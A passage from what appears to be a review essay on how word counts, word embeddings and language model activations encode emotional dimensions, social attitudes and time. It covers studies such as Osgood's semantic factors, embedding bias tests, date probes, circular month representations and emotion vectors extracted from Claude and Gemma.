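In 1957, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues described the emotional pattern that word counts would need to recover. They asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as dirty and clean or big and small, and looked for groups of scales that rose and fell together. They repeatedly found three factors, which Osgood called evaluation, potency and activity. Psychologists now usually call them valence, dominance (how much control a word suggests) and arousal. Osgood's method, the semantic differential, produced the same factors for paintings, sculptures and sonar signals. Across his studies, valence accounted for 16% to 34% of the variation in ratings, dominance for 7% to 8% and arousal for 5% to 6%, according to *Predicting Lexical Norms* (Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2018).

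Osgood's factors describe people's judgements and may not appear in a corpus. *The principals of meaning* (Hollis and Westbury, 2016) looked for them in word2vec embeddings, which were trained on Google News and represent each word as 300 numbers. Across 12,344 words with human ratings, pleasantness correlated slightly with 208 of the 300 numbers, and no single number represented it. The information seemed to be spread across the whole list.

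Principal component analysis gathered some of it back together. The first component correlated best with how common a word is (0.42) and the second with how concrete it is (0.64). Valence matched the fifth component (0.50) and dominance the seventh (0.38). Arousal had no component of its own, and its highest correlation among the first eight was 0.27, with the concreteness component. Hollis and Westbury conclude that the embeddings organize meaning primarily by affective distinctions, as Osgood's raters did. This seems too strong, since valence came first for Osgood but fifth here. The fifth component also matches pleasantness only roughly. Its top words were "picturesque", "splendid" and "magnificent", but its bottom words included several body parts that newspapers mention mainly in connection with disease, as well as "harmful".

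Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding might show both valence and arousal, as their emotion vectors did. Hollis and Westbury's results support this only for valence. The two studies aren't quite comparable, because the vectors came only from emotion words, while Hollis and Westbury's 12,344 words included "duct" and "mango". But Hollowell (2026) found the same imbalance between valence and arousal for emotion concepts too, in the fixed embeddings from which a language model starts (*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*).

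A different method can still recover arousal from text. To predict a rating for "betrayed", researchers find the rated words that appear in the most similar contexts and average their ratings. People supply those ratings, so the predictions don't come from text alone. *Reproducing affective norms with lexical co-occurrence statistics* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2015) reports that predictions made this way correlated with human ratings at 0.74 for valence, 0.57 for arousal and 0.62 for dominance.

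Arousal may be harder to predict than valence partly because people rate it less consistently, which limits how well any method can predict the ratings. In the largest set of English norms, about 20 people rated each word. When researchers split the raters into two halves and compared the averages, the halves agreed at 0.91 on valence but only 0.69 on arousal. The Dutch norms used by Vankrunkelsven and colleagues had 64 raters per word, and the halves agreed at 0.99 on valence and 0.97 on arousal. With those norms, text predicted arousal (0.73) almost as well as valence (0.78). The studies also differed in language and in how they measured co-occurrence, so better ratings may not fully explain the smaller gap.

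The same Dutch study gives some idea of what text misses. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues compared text with word associations, for which more than 70,000 people gave the first three words that came to mind in response to various prompts. With the same averaging method and the same 2,831 words, associations predicted valence at 0.91 and arousal at 0.84. Text explained only 2% or 3% of what associations left unexplained in the affective ratings, whereas associations explained 18% to 26% of what text left unexplained.

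Associations and ratings both come from people answering questions about isolated words, so they may agree partly because the tasks are alike. Their agreement alone therefore doesn't show that people's minds contain emotional information that never reaches the page. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues doubt that task similarity is the whole explanation, because it should also have given associations an advantage in predicting concreteness, which text and associations predicted equally well, at 0.87. Their argument has some force, but task similarity could matter more for feelings than for concreteness.

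Text is a poor guide to what a word brings to mind. Hollis and Westbury found a correlation of only 0.27 between how similar two words' embeddings are and how often one word makes people think of the other. The correlation is low partly because some associations don't depend on meaning. For example, "car" prompts "bar" because they rhyme, and "basic" prompts "instinct" because of the film.

Predicted ratings are useful because collecting real ones is slow. Hollis and colleagues (2017) used embeddings to estimate valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness for 78,286 words. They caution that the errors in such estimates are often not random, so estimated ratings can relate to other properties of words differently than real ratings would. If an embedding made medical words seem more unpleasant than people find them, a psychologist who used the estimates to study how fast people read unpleasant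 words would partly be studying how fast they read medical ones. Hollis and colleagues claim that their method only partly solves this problem.

### Attitudes

Word counts also pick up attitudes that few people would state in a questionnaire. Hollis and Westbury noticed this by accident in their first component, which best matched word frequency. It ran from "implement", "evaluate" and "strengthen" at one end to "hussy", "senorita" and "cherub" at the other. They suggest that the component may partly reflect gender, along with a habit of writing about women as acted upon and men as acting, but they warn against reading much into a few extreme words.

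*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) tested for attitudes more systematically. It started from the implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate the categories.

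The word-embedding association test replaces speed with similarity. It measures the similarity of two embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each flower or insect word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the pleasant words − average cosine of w with the unpleasant words

The size of the effect is then

d = [average s of the flowers − average s of the insects] / standard deviation of s across all the flowers and insects.

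In an invented example, the flowers have an average score of 0.18 and the insects −0.12. If the standard deviation across both groups is 0.2, then the effect size d is 0.30 / 0.2 = 1.5. The gap between the groups increases the standard deviation, so d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size, and 1.5 is a large effect. To check that the difference isn't due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the flowers and insects into two new groups and count how often the difference is as large.

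Caliskan and colleagues applied this to embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. For flowers and insects, d was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment with people. First names common among white Americans were closer to the pleasant words than first names common among Black Americans, with a d of 1.41, compared with 1.17 in the experiment. Every association they tested from earlier experiments went in the same direction in the embeddings as in people. The effect sizes are not directly comparable, because d reflects variation among words in the embeddings and among participants in the experiments.

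This design avoids some of the problems with the studies of novels, because earlier experiments had largely fixed both the word lists and the expected direction, leaving less room to choose cases after seeing the results. The association between wasps and unpleasantness can appear even if nobody has written on a web page that wasps are unpleasant. But each category is represented by a few dozen words at most, and a different selection of names could change the result.

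What the match shows about people is less clear. Writers may hold the attitudes and reveal them through their choice of words, or readers may pick up the associations from what they read, in which case the experiment measures the influence of text on people. A familiar stereotype can also slow down a person who doesn't believe it, and psychologists disagree about how far the implicit association test measures what someone believes.

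In one case, Caliskan and colleagues compared the embeddings with US labour statistics instead of a psychological test. They measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with female words as opposed to male ones, and this correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation. These associations reflected a fact about who does which job, but the embeddings stored it in the same form as the preference for white names. A fact about the workforce and a prejudice therefore cannot be told apart from the numbers alone.

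## Time in model activations, and its derivation from word counts

Time is easier to study than attitudes because nobody disputes that April follows March or that Cleopatra died before Dante. Louwerse and colleagues found that word counts put days, months and years roughly in order. Later, in 2023 and 2024, researchers found more detailed arrangements of dates inside language models, and in 2026 a mathematical account derived those arrangements from word counts.

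### Timelines and circles

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for dates in the activations of Meta's Llama-2 base models. They gave the models the names of about 37,500 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the titles of about 31,300 songs, films and books, and about 28,400 *New York Times* headlines. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name, title or headline and fitted linear probes to predict the dates from them. On items not used in fitting, the probes for the largest model reached an R² of 0.84 for year of death, 0.89 for release date and 0.75 for headline date. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

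A probe can predict dates well even if the model has no timeline. If the activations encode only that Cleopatra is ancient and Dante medieval, a probe fitted to dates could still score well by assigning each period its average date. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without the historical figures from one century, then tested them on those figures. They measured error as the share of other figures whose predicted dates are closer to a person's true date of death than that person's own predicted date, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out the century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 in the largest model. This makes it less likely that the probe relied on period labels alone, though they concede that a model with many overlapping period labels might pass the same test.

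The probes did not show that the models used the dates, so Gurnee and Tegmark also tested a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its activity at various levels while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed for each of the three works they tried. They used nine other units as a comparison. This is good evidence that the unit affects the output, but the sample of three famous works is small.

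Unlike dates, weekdays and months repeat. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few components from a large set, and grouped the components that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, one group placed the weekdays in calendar order on a circle, which, unlike a line, can keep Sunday next to Monday. Another group did the same for the months.

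The team then tested whether models calculate with these circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. In prompts about Monday, the researchers replaced Monday's position on the circle with that of another day, such as Thursday, and set the rest of the activation for that word to its average across all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. So the position on the circle carries nearly all the information about the day that this task requires.

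In that experiment the researchers had fitted the circle to labelled days, which partly imposed its shape. They repeated it in Mistral 7B using the plane that the autoencoder had found without labels, and the effect was only about a fifth weaker at the layer where they had found the plane. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so a circle can be decodable from a model that cannot use it for calendar arithmetic.

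Engels and colleagues also tested whether points between the days on the circle represent intermediate times. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activations from Monday's position towards Tuesday's, and "very early on Monday" moved them towards Sunday's. No single shift could move every day towards the next, because the direction to the next day is different at each point on the circle.

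In ordinary text, however, a position between two weekdays may have another cause. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether such positions reflect movement around the circle or a shift that the preceding words would give to any weekday. It takes tens of thousands of web passages that end in a weekday and substitutes each of the seven days in turn. If all seven move together, the passage has shifted the whole set, and the position of any one day doesn't mark a time between it and the next. As its title suggests, the paper disputes that the ring is continuous. The seven days can still lie on a circle in the right order even if the positions between them mean nothing.

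### How counts produce a circle

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their timelines as evidence against the view that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed that very simple statistics can produce the same shapes. It started with word embeddings, which encode only which words co-occur.

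Their explanation begins with a table that has one row and one column for each word. The entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) × P(j)].

M is close to the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), measured with natural logarithms, when the two words co-occur about as often as chance predicts. For a pair that co-occurs 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, M is 0.40 and the PMI is 0.41. The two measures differ more for strong associations, because M cannot exceed 2. In the earlier invented corpus, "betrayed" and "trust" co-occur 20 times as often as chance predicts, which gives an M of 1.8 and a PMI of 3.0.

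Levy and Goldberg's result about word2vec was exact only for embeddings long enough to fit every pair at once. According to Karkada and others (2025), shorter embeddings keep the leading eigenvectors of M. Suppose every word is given a number. Multiplying each of a word's entries in M by the number of the word that entry pairs it with, then adding the products, gives the word a new number. If every new number is the old one multiplied by the same factor, the list of old numbers is an eigenvector and the factor is its eigenvalue. A word's 300-number embedding consists, approximately, of its entries in the 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

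Finding the eigenvectors of a large table normally takes a computer, but if the table has enough symmetry, they can be written down by hand. Karkada and colleagues found that the table for the months nearly has this symmetry. How strongly two months associate depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and March associate about as strongly as June and August, and December and January about as strongly as April and May. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the table unchanged.

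Four seasons are enough to show what follows. In an invented example, each season has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.4 to the seasons on either side of it and 0.1 to the opposite season. The table has four eigenvectors:

| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

One pattern gives spring 1, autumn −1 and the other two seasons 0. The sum for spring is 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.9. The sum for autumn is −0.9, and the sums for summer and winter are 0 because the contributions of spring and autumn cancel. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.9.

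The pattern with the eigenvalue of 1.9 gives every season the same number, so it cannot distinguish them, and subtracting the average embedding removes it. The two patterns with equal eigenvalues then dominate. If we use one for horizontal position and the other for vertical, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although nothing in the procedure specifies that the year is a cycle. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, both axes stretch by the same factor, about 0.67 after the usual scaling, so the circle does not become an ellipse. The remaining pattern raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle.

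The equal pair consists of a cosine wave and a sine wave, each sampled four times a year. Any cycle of evenly spaced words has eigenvectors of this kind if association depends only on distance around the cycle. With twelve months, there is a pair of waves that repeats once a year, another that repeats twice, and so on. Slower waves have larger eigenvalues if association fades with distance in the way that Karkada and colleagues measured, by roughly the same proportion for each further month. They give the size of the wave that repeats n times per cycle as proportional to

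1 / √(1 + (πnσ)²),

where σ measures how slowly association fades, on a scale where the full cycle has length 2. If association falls by a factor of about 2.7 over a quarter of the cycle, σ is 0.5. The wave that repeats twice is then 56% as large as the wave that repeats once, and the wave that repeats three times is 39% as large. A plot of the two largest dimensions therefore shows a circle, and a third dimension shows the saddle, which the researchers liken to a Pringle.

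### Years, and what a date probe finds

Historical years do not repeat, so their sequence has two ends. Suppose the similarities among four successive decades are 1 for a decade with itself and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02 for decades that are one, two and three apart. After we subtract the average, the leading pattern is about 1, 0.55, −0.55 and −1, with an eigenvalue of 1.15, and it puts the decades in order. The next pattern is 1, −1, −1 and 1, with an eigenvalue of 0.71, and it separates the middle decades from those at the ends. Plotted together, the two patterns form an arch. An early, middle and late grouping like the one Louwerse and colleagues saw in the twentieth century may therefore come less from history than from the shape that any such sequence produces.

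With more years and more dimensions, faster and smaller waves add ripples to the arch. Karkada and colleagues checked this on 2.7 billion words of cleaned text from the English Wikipedia. They measured how the association between years weakens as the gap between them grows, used the result to predict the curve, and compared the prediction with the embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020. The match was close except for kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the gap between dates no longer explains how often they co-occur. Unlike the regular part of the curve, these kinks reflect what people have chosen to write about.

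A linear probe can read a date from such a curve even though no single direction in it is a straight timeline. The probe adds up the waves, with the slowest giving a rough date and each faster one correcting it. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a sequence in time, the squared error falls at least roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves available. Their proof covers evenly spaced words on a cycle, and in tests on the years 1900 to 2020 the error fell at about the predicted rate. This offers a simpler explanation for Gurnee and Tegmark's probe results. A high R² for dates shows that activations vary smoothly with time, and a table of word counts can provide enough structure for that.

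Llama-2 may have learned its dates from more than counts of word pairs. Karkada and colleagues studied the names of months and US states and the numerals for years, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had to date people such as Dante from their names. Word counts might place Dante near other medieval names, but a language model could also have learned the year of his death as a fact.

The theory also applies strictly only to word embeddings. The evidence for language models is that their activations form the shapes it predicts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the months formed a circle and the years a rippled curve. The model also showed effects that word counts would not produce. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and it was out of place in Gemma when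 the researchers gave the model the word alone. When they gave it "The month of the year is May" instead, "May" moved towards its place on the circle as the model processed the sentence.

Even for word embeddings, the real table has negative eigenvalues, while the theory assumes, for simplicity, that it has none. As a result, the theory usually gets the absolute sizes of the waves wrong, though it predicts their relative sizes and how often they repeat. This error matters little for explaining why months form a circle, because the circle depends on the relative sizes.

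### When the months never meet

Louwerse and colleagues left open the possibility that the order of the months might come only from calendars and timetables that list them. In an experiment relevant to this, Karkada and colleagues replaced the table entry for every pair of months with the value for words that co-occur only by chance, then computed embeddings of 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the similarities between their embeddings closely matched the associations that the researchers had removed.

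The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers edited the table, not the text, which makes the test somewhat less severe. Deleting the sentence "The ski season runs from December to March" would also remove evidence linking "ski" to each month, whereas editing the table keeps those links. The experiment shows that the circle does not need direct associations between months. It doesn't quite show that the circle would still appear in a corpus without such sentences, although Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work in which word analogies still worked after real deletions of this kind.

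The explanation is that the time of year is a latent variable that affects many other words. People mention skiing more when writing about winter and beaches more when writing about summer. In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, each word has a time of year at which it is most likely, and its probability falls smoothly on either side. For example, the probability of every seasonal word might follow a single wave over the year, from 80% above its average to 80% below. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, two words with the same peak will then co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance predicts. Words that peak three months apart will co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and words that peak six months apart only 0.68 times as often. Co-occurrence depends only on the interval between peaks, so the words' shared dependence on the time of year explains the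 symmetry that produced the circle.

This also explains why the months recover after the edit. "December" still co-occurs with "ski", which co-occurs with other winter words, and "August" has similar links to summer words. The eigenvectors for the seasons draw on all of these words, and their eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary. The edit changed only the 144 entries for pairs of months, in a table of 625 million, and with enough seasonal words such a change has almost no effect on the leading eigenvectors. Embeddings long enough to reproduce the edited table exactly would also lack the associations that the edit removed, but shorter embeddings have to keep the broad patterns, which restore those associations.

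To check that seasonal words were responsible, the researchers computed embeddings from a much smaller table containing only the months and ten highly seasonal words. They again removed the associations between months and again recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. However, the researchers picked the seasonal words by how closely their associations with the months followed a yearly wave, which requires knowing the order of the months beforehand. The test with the whole vocabulary is stronger evidence because it involved no such selection.

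For psychology, the mechanism matters more than the calendar result. A cause that affects enough words can leave a recoverable pattern even when its most obvious words never appear together, and anger might be such a cause, as winter is. The circular pattern requires words spaced evenly around a cycle, with associations that depend only on the distance between them, and words for feelings may not meet those conditions. Karkada and colleagues tested only time and geography.

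### Whether models use the geometry

Engels and colleagues' interventions show that two models use a circle for one kind of calendar arithmetic. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a broader connection between how models represent time and how well they reason about it. They began with 750 English questions about adding to dates, converting between time zones, or deciding whether an event came before or after a date. Translating these into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and writing the dates four ways in each of the five languages, produced 15,000 questions.

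Temporal linearity is the R² of linear probes for parts of a date, measured for each model and language. Models with higher temporal linearity tended to answer more questions correctly in English (correlation 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The correlation was weaker in German (0.44), Arabic (0.34) and Hausa (0.10). In Hausa, accuracy on date arithmetic was more closely related to fragmentation, meaning how badly a model's tokens broke up the date. One model, for example, split "Oktoba", the Hausa word for October, into three pieces. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.17 in English. In a regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models, fragmentation mattered more than linearity in Arabic and Hausa, while linearity mattered more in English, Chinese and German.

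A plausible interpretation is that a model must be able to read a date before an orderly representation of dates can help it. But the analyses are correlational, as Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not show that the representation improves the answers. More or better training could give a model both a clearer representation of time and better arithmetic, even if the model does not use the representation to do the arithmetic. The accuracy scores also reflect more than skill with dates. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored 41.5%, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 16.8%. The models had to answer without worked steps, and some may have failed because of that format. The word "linearity" could also mislead, because a linear probe can recover years even when their representations lie on a rippled curve.

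van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, intervened directly, on a different aspect of time. English verbs place events relative to the writer's present, so a text that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" comes from someone looking back. The researchers gave models this opening with different years and found the first year for which present or future verbs became more likely than past ones. They call it the associative current year. In 13 base models, it differed from the year in which the training data ended by an average of only 0.85 years.

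Word counts predict much of this. The OLMo2 models are trained in two stages on public data, and the researchers counted how often each year appeared in the same sentence as each tense. By these counts, the present was 2017 in the first stage's data and 2023 in the second's. Counting only the exact phrase gave 2020 and 2024. In the larger of the two models they studied, the present moved from 2022 to 2024 between the stages.

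In that model, a single direction in the activations for the year affected the choice of tense. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another changed the model's tense to suit the copied year. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, which decoding the year from it would not show. In early layers, however, the swap also worked more than 90% of the time with values copied from four-digit numbers that were not dates. The direction may therefore represent something about numbers that look like years, and the model may work out elsewhere whether they refer to time.

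Before post-training, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers to what year it was varied widely with the wording of the question. After training on example conversations, it consistently answered 2023. When the researchers shifted every year in those conversations by a fixed amount, the answer shifted by the same amount.

Changing one of these years usually did not change the other. The researchers trained a version of the smaller model to accept a stated current year at the start of a conversation, then tried 351 different years. The model repeated the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Told that the year was 1988, it answered 1988 when asked but still used the past tense for 2021. Results for newer models from other families were mixed. Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B always gave the stated year when asked. The tenses of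 the two smaller Qwen models matched it for only about 1% of the years, while those of Qwen3.5-27B matched it for 53%, the highest share of any model tested. Editing the model's weights could change either year, but no edit changed both.

van Adrichem and colleagues see the stubbornness of the associative year as consistent with the robustness that Karkada and colleagues found. The parallel is loose, because one result concerns instructions to a trained model and the other concerns changes to counts before any training. Their experiments do show that a model can use temporal structure from text without having a single representation of the present. A person who learns that the year is 1988 will normally change both the answer and the verbs.

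Each writer in the training data had their own present, so someone writing in 1950 would use the future tense for 1951. The model's boundary between past and future pools text from all these writers and lies near the end of the data. It reflects when the texts were written more than how any of the writers experienced time.

### Calendar order and story order

Knowing that June follows May is different from knowing what happened first in a story. A story might read, "Anna moved out. She had found the letters in a drawer that her husband kept locked." The husband hid the letters, Anna found them, and then she left, but the text mentions her departure first. Readers recover the order from the form "had found" and from what they know about marriages and locked drawers. Representing months as positions on a circle would not help, because the story doesn't mention any months.

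Almost all the evidence here about activations concerns calendar order. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes place people, works and news events on a historical timeline. Engels and colleagues studied weekdays and months, and Karkada and colleagues studied months and years. Bhatia and colleagues took all their questions, including those that ask whether one thing happened before another, from a set that fully specifies the year, month and day.

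The work on verb tense comes closest to stories, since tense is one of the clues readers use. But van Adrichem and colleagues chose sentences in which the tense depends only on the writer's present. They point out that their reasoning fails for a sentence such as "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there were", where the past tense is relative to 2030 and doesn't show when the writer was writing. Stories often shift their point of reference this way, as "had found" does in the example about Anna.

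## Emotion in model activations

The story about Anna doesn't name a feeling either, but most readers would guess that she felt betrayed when she found the letters. If a language model's activations contain directions for emotions, those directions should respond to stories like this one, not only to words like "angry". Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with emotion vectors extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell has since repeated part of their work in base models.

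### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

The vectors came from 205,200 stories that Claude itself wrote, 12 on each of 100 topics for each emotion. Within each story, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the overall average. Every emotion had the same topics, so the subtraction removes most of what the stories have in common.

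The remaining differences can still include things unrelated to emotion. To reduce these, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral text and found the directions along which its activations varied most, enough to account for half the variation. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector. In an invented example with three numbers per activation, angry stories average (5, 2, 1) and all stories average (4, 2, 3), so the difference is (1, 0, −2). If neutral text varies mainly in the first number, perhaps because it reflects sentence length, removing that direction makes the anger vector (0, 0, −2). A passage scores high for anger if its activations point in a similar direction.

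Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, pointed in similar directions, while those for joy and sadness pointed away from each other. The vector for "sad" made words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely in the model's output. These results don't show that the vectors respond to situations, because words for similar emotions appear in similar contexts.

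### Feelings that nobody names

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog of fourteen years has died. In another, someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. The vector for each intended emotion generally activated strongly on the matching message. Messages about betrayal activated several vectors at once, as we might expect, since betrayal can leave a person angry, sad and surprised.

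The messages don't name the emotion, but they do contain emotional language. The one meant to suggest guilt ends with "I feel terrible", and the one meant to suggest anger ends with "I want to scream". Phrases such as "passed away" also often appear near words about grief in any large corpus, so a method that only added up word associations might do well on this test.

The researchers also took these scores just before the assistant's reply. The "loving" score rose for all 12 original messages, presumably because the assistant was about to be kind. In a separate test with eight messages, scores taken just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (0.87) than scores taken at the end of the user's message (0.59). The scores therefore reflect both the user's situation and the tone of the coming reply.

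A stricter test changes only a number in the user's message. In one example, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two messages, but in later layers the "terrified" vector scored higher for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. Because the user is cheerful in both messages, the higher score reflects the danger rather than the user's expressed feeling.

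Adding up fixed word associations cannot produce this result. If each token always contributed the same numbers, replacing 1 with 8 would change the total by the same amount whether the sentence was about milligrams of Tylenol or metres of rope. The model must combine the number with the drug. It may well have learned about overdoses from medical warnings, but it still has to apply that knowledge to a message that contains no warning.

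Two other comparisons show a change between early and late layers. When a user reports not feeling an emotion, early layers still respond to the emotion word, but the response falls almost to zero by the late layers. When a user says a marriage is going well or badly and then describes an anniversary party in identical words, the late layers preserve the difference throughout that description, while the early layers mostly lose it. These are good demonstrations that context matters, but they rely on a few hand-written prompts and a single post-trained model.

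### The same recipe in a base model

Hollowell repeated the extraction on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 to the same design. He checked 300 by hand and found that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and that none used its name.

At layer 31 of 46, the first principal component correlated with valence at 0.72 (0.81 in Claude) and the second with arousal at 0.67 (0.66 in Claude). With only 45 rated emotions, the margins of error are wide, from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Both ranges include Claude's figures, so the data don't show that the two models differ.

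Hollowell nevertheless did not count arousal as replicated, because he required each match to hold across different layers and sets of emotions. Before layer 27, the correlation between the second component and arousal kept changing sign. When he calculated the components from random sets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer matched the second component about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

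In a second study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell applied the same method to three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a base and a post-trained version. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 0.71 | 0.50 |
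| Gemma 2 2B, post-trained | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, post-trained | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Here too, arousal's position among the components depended on the choice of emotions. When Hollowell calculated the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal moved to the third component in all six models, and that component correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.67 to 0.77. The second and third components are almost equally large there, so a small change in the word list can swap their order. The models still distinguish excited feelings from calm ones, but this isn't reliably their second-largest distinction.

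Post-training had little effect on either correlation. On average, it raised the valence correlation by 0.06 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.08. Both changes are smaller than 0.15, the threshold Hollowell had set in advance for a real change. He acknowledges that this threshold was stricter than necessary, so the changes may still be real.

These results are good evidence that predicting text is enough for a model to learn to arrange emotions by pleasantness. The test used Claude's stories, but Gemma's base models had already learned the arrangement. Hollowell didn't intervene on the activations in either study, so his results show that the arrangement can be decoded from them, but not that Gemma uses it.

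The evidence on unnamed feelings is weaker. Hollowell also gave the 12 messages to the 27B base model, and the intended emotion never had the highest score. Some vectors scored high on every message, so he subtracted each vector's average across the messages. The intended emotion then ranked in the top 15 of 171 for all 12. This suggests that the activations contain the information, but he chose the correction after the first test failed and treats the result only as a clue. He also measured at the end of the user's message, which was the less informative position in Claude. He has not tried the changed-number tests on his base models.

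### What the embedding table already contains

Before its first layer runs, a language model looks up each token in an embedding table. The table has the same list of numbers for "trust" in every sentence, and the layers then modify that list according to context. Hollowell used the table to estimate how much of the emotion geometry depends on context. For each story, he averaged the table's entries for every token from the 50th onward, then built 171 vectors in the usual way without running any layers. Averaging ignores word order, so "not afraid, only tired" and "not tired, only afraid" have the same average.

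In all six models, the first component of these vectors correlated with valence at about 0.5. The second correlated with arousal at 0.12 to 0.18, too weakly to distinguish from zero. In the 27B base model, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31.

Word association alone can therefore explain a large part of the valence result. Stories about joy and stories about grief use different words even when they avoid "joy" and "grief", and averaging those words separates many pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. The layers raise the valence correlation by 0.21 to 0.29 between the table and the layer that Hollowell analysed. But a high correlation with valence is still weak evidence that a model tracks what happens in a story.

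Hollowell fitted a mathematical map from the smallest base model's emotion vectors to those of the largest, using four fifths of the emotions. The map placed every remaining emotion closest to its own vector in the larger model. The same caution applies to this more impressive result, which need not mean that both models had discovered the same deep structure. In a version of the test that used different story topics for the two models, comparing which words the stories contained worked as well as the maps. It matched about 88% of the emotions correctly without using a language model's activations.

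The figure for arousal rises by 0.24 to 0.49 between the table and the later layer. The low figures for the table show that arousal isn't its second-largest pattern, but arousal could still be present in smaller patterns. The baseline therefore doesn't establish Hollowell's conclusion, in his first study, that the network has to build arousal for itself. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues could predict arousal from Dutch word counts with the help of human ratings. In his second study, Hollowell suggests that valence may belong to words and arousal to situations, but says that his tests can't settle the question.

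Even the valence figure depends on the cleaning step. Without it, the correlation was below 0.08 in the tables of the four smaller models, because larger patterns dominated the first component. Hollowell suspects these patterns reflect things like word frequency and formatting, but didn't measure what they contain. The table also differs from a simple set of word counts, because training adjusts it together with the layers. The Tylenol example remains better evidence that a model works out emotional significance from context, since an average of table entries could not explain it.

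### Size and language

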